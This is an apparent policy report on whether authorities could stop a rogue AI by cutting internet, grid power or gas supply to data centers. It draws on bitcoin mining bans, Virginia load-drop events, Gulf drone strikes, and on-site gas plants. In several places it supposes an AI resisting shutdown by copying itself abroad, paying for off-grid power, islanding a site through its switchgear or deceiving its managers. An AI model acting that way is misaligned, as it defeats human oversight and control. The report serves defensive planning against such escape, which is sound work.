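Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and to coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that routes traffic between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and exchange points. The directory may be the easiest target, because nine of the 12 organizations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But a capable AI could store the addresses and work without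 the directory. The physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and traffic can take many alternative routes. A shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety, military operations and industrial control systems, and the AI would keep running on the computers it had already reached.

Vermeer's last option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needed, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the AI's copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work, but they are highly speculative, and people could lose control of them too. A hunter/killer AI's owners could run it on whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to find computers wherever it could, but a widespread blackout would remove that advantage.

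Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread around the world, so preventing that situation is essential. Vermeer suggests that if people can identify specific targets, authorities might cut power to a group of data centers or a region instead of using an electromagnetic pulse.

Blacking out a region would still be dangerous. According to the Department of Energy's order to Duke Energy, a 2021 winter storm that left millions of people in Texas and nearby states without power caused over 200 deaths. Disconnecting only the data centers would avoid most of that harm, but officials would need to know which breakers to open and whom to call. Vermeer recommends planning for this before a crisis so that many local and national authorities can act together quickly.

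## What has happened when computing lost its electricity?

There is no known case of people cutting a data center's power to stop an AI. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of computing, starting with a government's order that utilities cut off bitcoin miners.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners earn money by running specialized computers that guess the answers to numerical puzzles. Analysts measure the miners' total computing power, called the hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion guesses. Analysts can estimate the world total from how quickly miners find answers, but it is much harder to tell where the machines are.

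*New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share of the world's Bitcoin hashrate fell from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021. Then Beijing banned mining, and the provinces carried out the ban. China Services Info's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* reports that on May 25 Inner Mongolia announced checks of places where miners might operate, including data centers and internet cafes. On June 9, Qinghai ordered all mining projects to close.

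Sichuan used its electricity suppliers to shut down cryptocurrency miners. According to South China Morning Post's *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies*, a notice required the provincial branch of State Grid, the world's largest utility, to close 26 suspected mining companies by Sunday, June 20. Every electricity provider also had to investigate its customers, immediately cut off any miners it found, and report the results within days. The provincial planning agency would track electricity use and report on it daily. The miners lost power early that Sunday.

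The 26 companies were easy to find because they had registered with the government and set up in designated industrial zones. The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply* warned that the order might work less well on smaller miners, who bought electricity privately from small power plants outside State Grid.

The immediate effect was a 38 percent fall in world hashrate in June, and the mining that operators declared in mainland China dropped to effectively zero (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the lowest daily world hashrate at 57.47 EH/s, on June 27.

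But by December 21, less than six months later, world hashrate had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, almost its level before the ban. It reached a record 248.11 EH/s in February 2022. DSHR's Blog's *The Great Mining Migration* (2021) describes containers of mining machines arriving abroad, mostly in the United States, Kazakhstan and Canada. Not all of the recovery came from machines moved out of China, since American mining was already growing quickly before the ban.

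Some miners never left China. The country's reported hashrate jumped from zero in August to 30.47 EH/s in September, or 22 percent of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks that miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. It thinks it more likely that many had kept running and routed their internet connections through other countries until they felt safe enough to stop hiding their location. The center gets its location data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power, and a miner can mislead a pool about where it is. The data also showed mining in Germany and Ireland, where the center knew of no significant operations.

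World hashrate therefore did fall, but China's share probably never dropped to the reported zero. The center says that underground miners relied mainly on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. In January 2022, China's reported share was 21 percent, or about 40 EH/s, which is more than half of the 70.9 EH/s it had in May 2021, before the ban took effect.

Four years of prohibition did not end Bitcoin mining in China. The country had 14 percent of the world's hashrate at the end of October 2025, according to a Reuters report on GulfBase (2025). The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) says that the industry had moved off-grid, and that suppliers of mining machines often named Xinjiang, in the far west, as the location.

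The Sichuan shutdown suggests that a deliberate cutoff can be fast. Officials used existing utilities and customer records to shut down known sites within days. The case gives much less reason to expect a cutoff to be complete, even in a country where the state owns most of the grid. The Chinese government also could not stop cryptocurrency miners from plugging in their machines abroad.

Kazakhstan, which took in many of the displaced miners, soon struggled to supply them with electricity. Its hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021. Repeated power outages late that year and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 forced miners to suspend operations. The government also raised taxes on mining and began cracking down on unregistered miners. Even so, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put the hashrate for January at 24.79 EH/s, only 9 percent below the peak. Short interruptions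 did little lasting harm to miners who could switch their machines back on.

### Data centers that left the grid in Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Automatic equipment tried to restore the line three times from each end, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each made the local voltage drop sharply.

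About 1,500 MW of data center load dropped off the grid, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, investigated. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centers' own controls had moved the computers to backup power, and that utility equipment had disconnected none of the load. Some of these controls count disturbances and typically switch a site to backup after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third voltage drop and did not return for hours.

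*A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 70 data centers were involved when a power line malfunctioned and roughly 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid. In February 2025, another line malfunctioned and about 40 data centers in Virginia switched to backup power, again removing roughly 1,500 MW of demand.

A much larger event followed on July 22, 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives preliminary findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion. A wire pulled free from its fitting at 7:56 a.m., apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. Data centers using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The loss of demand raised the grid's voltage, which made more data centers switch about a minute later. In all, about 3,800 MW of demand left the grid, the most PJM had ever seen in such an event. The data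 centers returned to grid power within 30 minutes.

All three events show that deliberately cutting off only the grid connection might achieve little. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), writes that this kind of switch to backup power is a clean success from inside a data center, because the computers keep working. In 2024, many of them ran for hours without the grid, which would have given an AI on those machines plenty of time to copy itself elsewhere, unlike one at a site without full backup, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta.

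The Virginia events also give some idea of how much load people could disconnect at once. PJM was supplying almost 100,000 MW when the 3,800 MW of load disconnected in July 2026. The grid's frequency rose to 60.092 hertz, and operators reduced power plant output to bring supply and demand back within acceptable limits in nine minutes. PJM reported no significant effect on the grid's reliability.

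Texas has less room for error because its grid is smaller. ERCOT has estimated that losing more than about 2,600 MW of demand at once would put the system at risk of failure, according to Blunt and Hiller. On that estimate, Texas could safely disconnect two one-gigawatt sites at once but not three. Operators could probably disconnect more in a planned cutoff by lowering power plant output as each site went offline. But disconnecting sites one after another would give an AI at the last one time to react.

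Regulators now want data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances. NERC has to propose its first binding rules for large computing sites by December 31, 2026, and PJM expects minimum standards for riding out disturbances in 2027. A draft that Wharton presented in August would also require the owners and operators of most sites of 50 MW or more to register with NERC, creating a registry like PJM's that reaches beyond PJM's 13 states.

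### Drone strikes on data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, local authorities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) cut the power to AWS data centers after objects struck one site on March 1 and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes AWS as saying that the fire department "shut off power to the facility and generators" while it fought the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Reuters' *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* (2026) says that the authorities eventually cut power to two clusters of data centers.

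AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by striking nearby. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

Unlike the faults in Virginia, the fire department cut off the backup power along with the grid supply. It used its ordinary authority to make a burning building safe and needed no special legal theory about AI or the electricity system. But the company wanted the fire out, whereas a developer that wanted to keep its AI running might lock the gates.

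AWS divides its data centers into regions, each with at least three "availability zones", separate sites no more than 100 kilometers apart. Customers often plan for one zone to take over if another fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so those plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The third zone kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two.

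AWS sent traffic around the damaged zones where it could. In updates reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), it advised customers to recover from backups in other regions and suggested the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific. One customer, the software company Kong, had restored part of its service from another region by the evening of March 2, though its own customers could not yet change their settings, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

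In September, however, MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) still listed its customers' databases in Bahrain as out of operation and unable to move. That month AWS said that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones, but that most customers had been able to resume operations in other regions. The war had put AWS's Bahrain region out of service for at least half a year, but outside the Gulf the disruption was small. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) contrasts this limited disruption with earlier AWS software failures that caused outages around the world.

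A model stored only in the unrecoverable zone would have been lost, though a power cut alone would not have erased it. A model with a copy in Europe could have been running again within days or less if free computers were available there. Companies routinely make such copies to protect against fires and broken equipment, so an AI might not need to arrange its own.

### How well do these cases predict what an AI could do?

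Bitcoin mining is unusually easy to move because the machines work independently and can run in small groups. Many miners also already had practice moving them. Rauchs found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 percent during the 2020 rainy season, as miners brought their equipment south for cheap hydropower. A slow connection can cost a miner some income, but miners can still work in many more places than a company that trains the largest AI models.

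The chips that train those models need a lot of power in one place, heavy cooling and very fast connections to one another. Workers could ship them abroad but would then need a suitable building, and even the fastest large AI sites take more than a few months to build. If China or the United States cut off electricity to all its AI data centers, the world would probably take longer to replace that computing capacity than it took to replace China's bitcoin mining.

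However, an AI doesn't need to replace all of that capacity to keep running. A miner has to hide or ship its machines because its business depends on them, but a model can leave its machines behind if it finds others. More efficient models could run in more places. The AWS customers who restarted their services in other regions are a better comparison than the miners, and they needed days rather than months.

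The record so far probably understates what a capable AI could evade, because none of these computer users was trying to defeat a deliberate cutoff by people who feared them. The data centers in Virginia were protecting their equipment from voltage swings, and the AWS customers were following disaster plans. The Chinese miners did try to evade the authorities, but they were businesses looking for cheap electricity, and some had made themselves easy targets by registering. An AI that expected a cutoff could prepare much earlier, by placing copies abroad or paying for off-grid power under a company's name.

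People might also do more to stop a misaligned AI than China did to stop cryptocurrency mining. China banned mining to protect its financial system and save energy, and local officials and power plant owners may have had little reason to search hard for customers who paid their bills. A government that believed an AI was about to take over would have much stronger reasons to search. It could offer rewards to technicians and landlords who knew where the machines were, and destroy a site if its owner refused to shut it down.

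## Do on-site gas plants take the switch away from the grid?

A government that wanted to stop an AI might not be able to do so by having the local utility cut the power. Many developers now build gas power plants beside their data centers to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power, because the plant is on the data center's side of the meter that records what the site buys from the utility. Some of these sites also have a grid connection, but others run entirely on their own plants.

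### Four ways to connect a site

Holbrook and colleagues distinguish four arrangements, which differ in what a utility could achieve by opening its breaker.

| Arrangement | Normal source of power | Effect of opening the utility's breaker | Who can stop the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | The grid, with on-site generators only for backup | The site runs on backup power until its fuel runs out | The data center's staff |
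| Grid-parallel | The grid and an on-site plant | The site keeps whatever its own plant can produce | The plant's operator and the data center's staff |
| Export-only | An on-site plant that can also send power to the grid | The plant can no longer export, but can still supply the data center | The plant's operator and the data center's staff |
| Off-grid | An on-site plant | None, because there is no working connection | The plant's operator and the data center's staff |

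A grid-parallel site may depend on the grid heavily or hardly at all. Suppose a 1,000 MW data center has 250 MW of its own generation and imports the rest. Opening the utility's breaker would leave it with a quarter of its power, which could still run many copies of a model. If it instead had 1,200 MW of its own generation and could import up to 250 MW, opening the breaker would leave it fully powered while the plant was running, and shutting down only the plant would leave it with 250 MW from the grid. To black out either site, people would have to cut both supplies.

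An export-only site is not allowed to draw power from the grid, but its wires could still carry power in from it. Anyone who shut down the plant to cut off the site's power would therefore need to open the grid breaker too.

A site that generates enough of its own power can also disconnect from the grid and keep running, which engineers call islanding. A company that expected a cutoff, or an AI that controlled the site's switchgear, could do this before the utility acted.

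Many developers plan to connect to the grid later. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis began on gas turbines and then moved to grid power. Amazon plans a plant of up to 7.65 GW in West Texas, with 35 turbines and no grid connection at first. The company says the campus is designed to move to grid service when it can, according to Thomas's *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants* (2026). Another Texas project, for an undisclosed AI lab, should have 486 MW of on-site power in late 2027 and could get a grid connection of up to 800 MW from 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (2026).

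Connecting the site to the grid later might not let the utility shut it down. If the owner keeps the gas plant as backup, the site has two power supplies and becomes harder to black out.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

A gas turbine burns gas to spin blades, much as a jet engine does. A piston engine works like a truck's engine but burns natural gas. A fuel cell turns gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

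| Equipment | Size of one unit | Speed | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbines | About 400 MW | Slow to start, especially with a steam turbine attached | First delivery slots after 2030 |
| Turbines derived from jet engines | 30 to 115 MW | Increase their output in 5 to 8 minutes | Scarce, though some buyers resell their slots |
| Medium-speed piston engines | 5 to 20 MW | Change output quickly | Manufacturers are expanding fast |
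| High-speed piston engines | 0.5 to 4.5 MW | Change output quickly | Manufacturers are expanding fast |
| Fuel cells | Small modules, joined into large banks | Need capacitors to cover sudden jumps in demand | Nearly all orders go to one company, Bloom Energy, which is expanding |

Data center developers compete with utilities for turbines, but utilities have less interest in piston engines. Holbrook and colleagues therefore see new orders shifting toward engines. They count 22 manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, expects to raise its annual output from 3.5 GW in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030.

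Cost is unlikely to stop AI developers from building on-site gas plants. A power plant for 1 GW of computing hardware typically costs about $5 billion, which Holbrook and colleagues estimate a developer could earn back in 20 days of selling inference.

### How much AI runs on its own gas?

Published totals for on-site gas capacity range from about 3 GW to 181 GW because they measure different things. The research firm Cleanview tracks gas plants for US data centers. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 115 GW, of which 15.8 GW was under construction and 4.9 GW was operating, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

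Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect about 3 GW of IT capacity in the US to run on behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026. This roughly agrees with Cleanview's figure of 4.9 GW of generation, because a plant needs spare machines and has to power the cooling as well as the computers. For example, OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has a permit for 2,582 MW of engines to run 1,400 MW of computing hardware, or 1.84 MW of engines per megawatt of hardware. At that ratio, 4.9 GW of generation would support about 2.7 GW of IT capacity.

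SemiAnalysis also tracks 75 GW of binding equipment orders for behind-the-meter AI sites. That is less than the total announced, because many projects have ordered nothing, but much more than developers are building or operating, because they order machines years in advance.

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, has the highest count, at 181 GW of announced gas generation alongside data centers worldwide, including 165 GW in the United States. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) notes that the count includes data centers not meant for AI and proposals at every stage, and isn't a forecast. In March, BloombergNEF had counted only 2 GW operating worldwide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

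The plants already running matter most for a deliberate cutoff, and their combined capacity is growing quickly. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a Cleanview report from June 2026, Thomas put operating capacity at about 2 GW, three quarters of it at xAI's sites near Memphis, and estimated that the total would reach between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending on delays. By October it had almost reached 5 GW.

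Growth in construction is harder to judge. The June report listed 1.2 percent of about 90 GW as under construction, or roughly 1.1 GW. In October, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since the June report, which would make it about 4 GW rather than 15.8 GW. Cleanview may have revised its method when it replaced its periodic reports with a tracker updated daily.

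US data centers together draw about 23 GW on average, and most still rely on the grid. But the companies that build the most capable models are among the biggest buyers of on-site power. By June, AI labs including OpenAI and Anthropic had signed leases for more than 10 GW of on-site power. Utilities may therefore lose the ability to cut power to the most advanced AI sooner than to ordinary computing.

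### OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County

Vantage Data Centers is building the Shackelford County campus for OpenAI, and VoltaGrid will supply the power. In September, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that the site was about to start operating off-grid with over 500 Jenbacher engines of 4.25 MW each. Five hundred such engines could produce 2,125 MW.

VoltaGrid's original permit covered 210 engines and 709 MW. On November 19, Texas replaced it with a permit for 620 engines and 2,582 MW, according to Thomas (2026) in *Texas Clears the Way*.

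The plant has so many engines that it would be hard to stop by shutting them down one at a time. With Epoch AI's allowance for cooling, the campus would need between 1,680 and 1,960 MW at its peak. If VoltaGrid installed all 620 engines, roughly 150 to 215 of them could be out of service before the computers ran short of power. To stop the whole site, people would do better to open the breakers where the engines' output comes together, or the ones that feed each building.

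The engines also need regular work. Caterpillar, another manufacturer, gives 20,000 running hours as an illustrative interval for a top-end overhaul, which renews parts such as cylinder heads and valves. An engine that runs 8,000 hours a year reaches that point in two and a half years, so a fleet of 500 would need

500 engines ÷ 2.5 years = 200 overhauls a year.

That is about four a week, and 620 engines would need nearly five. Jenbacher engines can require major work at 60,000 or 80,000 hours, so on this schedule every third or fourth overhaul would be major. Mechanics also have to change oil, filters and spark plugs much more often.

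Overhauls may not be spread evenly around the average. If VoltaGrid started all the engines within a few months, none would need a top-end overhaul for over two years, and then hundreds would need one at about the same time. The spare engines let crews take some engines out of service early and spread out the work.

Holbrook and colleagues list what a permanent off-grid plant needs besides scheduled maintenance: people on duty every day, remote monitoring, a local team to respond to faults, spare parts, and mechanics for unplanned repairs. Remote monitoring lets a small staff watch many engines, and software may take over more of that job. But someone still has to open the engine and replace worn parts with new ones, which may come from factories on another continent.

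Going off-grid therefore removes the utility's ability to deliberately cut a site's power, but it makes the site's dependence on upkeep more immediate. If its engines wear out, an off-grid site can't fall back on the utility and has only its remaining engines and whatever backup it keeps. A missed overhaul would not stop an engine that day, though, and a new fleet with many spares could run without proper upkeep for some time.

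### Why an off-grid plant is hard to keep stable

A large grid absorbs sudden changes in demand because thousands of generators share them. An off-grid plant has to absorb them alone, and AI training makes that difficult. The chips in a training run compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power use can jump and drop quickly.

At Colossus 1, demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. A 20 MW swing would be 0.02 percent of the roughly 100,000 MW that PJM was supplying on the morning of July 22, 2026, but 10 percent of the output of a 200 MW plant running alone.

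A turbine's fuel valves can't follow changes that fast. When demand jumps, the extra energy at first comes from the spinning shaft, which slows and lowers the frequency of the electricity. When demand falls, the shaft speeds up. Repeated swings can also twist the shaft back and forth until it wears out. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to deal with the problem.

Turbines' emissions of nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide also rise sharply below about half of full output, or about 35 percent with upgrades. A drop in computing demand can push a turbine below that level, so the operator has to allow for this in its air permit.

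Short circuits are another difficulty because breakers normally detect them by a surge of current. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current into a short circuit, but the electronics on batteries and fuel cells limit them to about 1.2 to 2 times. On a site with only batteries and fuel cells, the surge could be too small to trip the breaker.

Operators can solve much of this with extra equipment, such as batteries, flywheels and capacitors. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, which builds on-site power plants, said in July that battery capacity averaged half of gas capacity across its data center clients. Some of this equipment would be new at the scale planned. Project Jupiter, a 2.45 GW fuel cell plant planned in New Mexico for another OpenAI campus, would need about 1.6 GW of capacitors if it followed Bloom Energy's usual ratio. The largest existing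 installation that Holbrook and colleagues cite has 58 MW.

The extra equipment makes an accidental blackout less likely, but it also keeps the computers running longer after someone stops the generators. Anyone cutting the power deliberately would have to disconnect the batteries too. To restart the plant afterward, staff would need their own batteries or a diesel generator, because they couldn't draw on the grid.

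Some developers accept more outages than a grid customer would. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that expect to have power 99 or 99.9 percent of the time while off-grid, which means about 88 or 9 hours a year without it. A company that sells inference from such a site has a strong reason to keep copies of its models running elsewhere.

### Who controls the switch at a private plant?

At an off-grid site, the people who can directly cut the power work for private companies. In Shackelford County, VoltaGrid's staff could stop the engines, the data center's staff could disconnect the buildings, and OpenAI could shut down its software. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, couldn't do any of these remotely, and its instructions to disconnect within 30 minutes apply only to sites connected to its grid.

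A private power company may be slower to shut off power than a utility. VoltaGrid sells power under long-term contracts that guarantee the amount and reliability of supply. Holbrook and colleagues say that such contracts tend to carry more penalties for interruptions than a utility's do. An employee who stopped the engines on a suspicion could cost the company a lot of money, so the contract would need to specify when a safety shutdown is allowed and who pays for it.

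But a separate power company gives outsiders someone else to persuade, and some sites don't have one. xAI built the plant for Colossus 2 for its own use, so the company that develops the AI also controls its main source of electricity. If xAI's managers refused to stop a model, or the model had deceived them, outsiders would have no independent supplier to ask. A government could still get a court order or send police or soldiers to open the breakers. Cutting off the gas might also work at sites that depend on a pipeline.

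Off-grid sites are easier to cut off in one respect. When one shuts down, its generation stops too, whereas a grid-connected site leaves the grid with surplus power. Officials could therefore shut down several off-grid sites at once without disturbing the grid's frequency or cutting off homes and hospitals.

Like other large AI sites, these plants are hard to hide. Permit applications often list the exact machines. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* used satellite images to count nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two Memphis-area sites. Cleanview's tracker also includes a gas plant in West Jordan, Utah, one of the largest of its kind, that opened with almost no media attention. Officials relying on a grid operator's list of large customers might miss a plant like that.

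### Air permits and the courts

A data center that avoids the grid operator still has to deal with air pollution regulators. Federal law regulates a plant by its "potential to emit", the pollution it would produce in a year of running at full output. A typical gas plant needs a full review, with air quality modeling and public comment, if that figure is above 250 tons for any one pollutant. The review can add years. The limit is lower where the air is already bad. In Dallas and Houston, it is 25 tons for the pollutants that form smog.

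Even fairly clean engines reach 250 tons quickly at this scale. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 250 MW plant that emits 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides for each kilowatt-hour:

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g/kWh = 219 million grams, or about 241 US tons a year.

At 259 MW, the plant would exceed the threshold. Developers can stay below it by accepting a legal cap on fuel use or running hours, or by choosing cleaner equipment.

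Project Jupiter tried both. In November 2025 its developers applied for two separate gas plants, each just under the limit. One could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developers offered to cap it at 248.9. New Mexico's regulators said they couldn't enforce a cap so close to the limit. The developers lowered the cap to 245 tons, received about 7,155 public comments, and withdrew both applications in April 2026. They then reapplied with fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year.

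The New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit process in August. On September 17 it unanimously lifted that order (Salas, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, 2026), and it rejected two challenges to the project (KSFR, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*, 2026). But in early November the state and the developers asked to delay the public hearing on the permit. The finished buildings still had no power (Gentin, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, 2026).

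An air permit can hold up a very large AI site. But regulators review the plant's emissions, not the AI it powers, so a developer with clean enough equipment can get a permit quickly. Texas approved a proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant in under four weeks, for a fee of $900.

Permitting also gives officials less power over plants that already have permits. Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause in data center permits in 2026, but watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions in the following weeks, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). Foxhall (2026) reports in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* that approvals resumed in November after Abbott lost the election.

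Within days, the state approved about 5 GW of new on-site gas for data centers, bringing the permitted total to about 26 GW. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised another pause but says a governor cannot stop data centers that already have their permits. That would include the Shackelford County plant.

Courts can act against a plant that is already running, but they may take a long time. Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, and its power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let xAI run turbines there for up to 12 months without an air permit because it considered them temporary. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued under the Clean Air Act, alleging that xAI had run dozens of turbines illegally.

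The US Justice Department claimed the power to end the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's turbines. In October a federal judge, Debra Brown, let the department join the case but not dismiss it on its own, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) explains. On October 30 she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan. That ruling doesn't settle whether xAI broke the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

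xAI has also told a federal appeals court that the US military relies on Grok, its AI model, for targeting. A government that wanted to shut down such a site in an emergency might have to overrule its own armed forces as well as the company.

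## Can the gas supply be cut instead?

An off-grid data center has no utility breaker for officials to open, but most of these sites burn gas that other companies produce and deliver. If the owner locked the gates, officials could ask the pipeline company to close a valve. How well that worked would depend on which valve the company closed and how much fuel the site had stored.

### From the well to the engine

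| Step | Who controls the flow | Work that people do | Use of grid electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | The producer | Check equipment daily and haul away water | Many wells need it for pumps and controls |
| Gathering lines and processing plant | The gathering or processing company | Run and repair the plant, which removes water and other unwanted substances | Output falls when the power fails |
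| Main pipeline and compressor stations | The pipeline company | Watch pressure and flow from a control room, and repair compressors | Some compressors have electric motors; others burn gas from the line |
| Branch line | The pipeline company or the data center's developer | Inspect the line and maintain its valves | Little, because pressure in the main line usually pushes the gas through |
| The site's fuel system | The power plant's operator | Adjust the pressure and check the gas quality | None at an off-grid site |

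The wells need the most frequent attention. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (FERC and NERC, 2021) describes workers called pumpers, who may drive many miles a day to check dozens of wells. Wells often bring up water along with the gas. If icy roads stop crews from removing the water, the tanks fill and the wells shut down automatically.

Pipelines tolerate failures better. The US network has about 302,000 miles of transmission pipe and more than 1,400 compressor stations, which pressurize the gas to keep it moving. According to an MIT report quoted by INGAA (2018), the pipeline industry's trade group, the transmission system can keep operating at high pressure with half its compressors out of service. Crews can also build a temporary bypass around a failed station, according to the American Gas Association (2022).

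The gas supply has valves at every step. On a main pipeline, federal safety rules allow no more than 20 miles between them, even in open country. Controllers can operate some equipment remotely, and technicians can close valves by hand. For a deliberate cutoff, the most useful valve is the one where a branch line leaves the main pipeline, because closing it stops gas only to that branch.

Closing a valve farther upstream could cut off many other customers while gas still reaches the AI site. NERC's *Special Reliability Assessment* (2017) notes that gas moves through a pipeline at no more than about 30 miles an hour, which gives operators time to redirect it around a failure. Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana have a dense pipeline network close to many gas fields. In New England, by contrast, losing almost any major pipeline, compressor station or import terminal at peak demand would probably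 force some power plants to shut down. Many of the largest off-grid AI sites are in Texas, where rerouting is easiest.

### Firm and interruptible contracts

A large gas user normally buys gas from one company and pays another to carry it. *Reliable Energy* (2025), a report by the National Petroleum Council, a mostly industry group that advises the US energy secretary, describes the main types of pipeline service. A customer with a firm contract pays to reserve space in the pipe, even if it doesn't use that space, and the pipeline company must deliver the gas except in events beyond its control. A customer with an interruptible contract pays only for the gas the pipeline carries, and gets space only after firm customers have taken theirs.

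Many power plants buy interruptible service because they don't run all the time. An AI data center runs constantly, and it earns so much from each hour of inference that the reservation fee for firm service is a small expense. Its steady demand also suits the pipeline, since firm service is usually based on a customer taking the same amount of gas every hour.

Firm gas service guarantees delivery only up to a daily maximum. Holbrook and colleagues describe a Texas campus, Nexus Hubbard, with a contract for 150 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 750 MW of the engines it has ordered. Its pending air permit covers 5,230 MW, which would need about seven times as much gas. To run everything in the permit, the owner would have to arrange for more gas from a supplier.

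These contracts make it harder to cut off a customer because of what its computers are doing. On pipelines between states, the contract sets a customer's priority, and federal rules forbid the pipeline company from favoring or penalizing customers for who they are. Local gas utilities have more freedom. In a shortage, state rules may let them cut off power plants before homes, according to NERC. But those rules are for shortages, as are the federal emergency powers over gas in the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978. Section 202(c), the emergency power discussed earlier, covers electricity, not gas.

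### How long would the site keep running?

A 1 GW plant produces 24 million kWh in a day. If it turns 40 percent of the gas's energy into electricity, and a cubic foot of gas contains about 0.30 kWh of energy, the plant burns

24 million kWh ÷ 0.40 ÷ 0.30 kWh per cubic foot = 200 million cubic feet a day.

The Nexus Hubbard contract covers 150 million cubic feet for 750 MW, which is the same rate of 200 million per gigawatt. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County would burn roughly 340 to 390 million cubic feet at its peak.

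After someone closes the valve, the plant can draw on the gas still in the pipe, which engineers call linepack. A mile of 16-inch pipe has a volume of a little under 7,000 cubic feet. At about 800 pounds per square inch, it holds around 60 times as much gas as it would at normal air pressure, or roughly 400,000 cubic feet. A 10-mile branch line would hold about 4 million cubic feet. The plant burns more than 8 million an hour, so it would empty the branch in about half an hour. It might stop sooner, especially if it had turbines, which generally need higher-pressure gas than piston engines do.

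The main pipeline holds much more, but not all of that gas is spare. The National Petroleum Council describes a pipeline that can carry 675 million cubic feet a day and contains 404 million when full, more than 14 hours of flow. At full flow, the operator needs all of that gas in the pipeline to maintain the pressure promised to customers with firm contracts.

Storage on the site could last longer. Cooling gas until it becomes liquefied natural gas (LNG) shrinks it to about 1/600 of its volume. A gallon of LNG turns back into about 83 cubic feet of gas, so one day's supply for the 1 GW plant is

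200 million cubic feet ÷ 83 = 2.4 million gallons.

That is about 240 tanker loads of 10,000 gallons each, or one every six minutes. Compressed gas takes up more room, so if a large trailer carries half a million cubic feet, the same plant would need 400 trailers a day.

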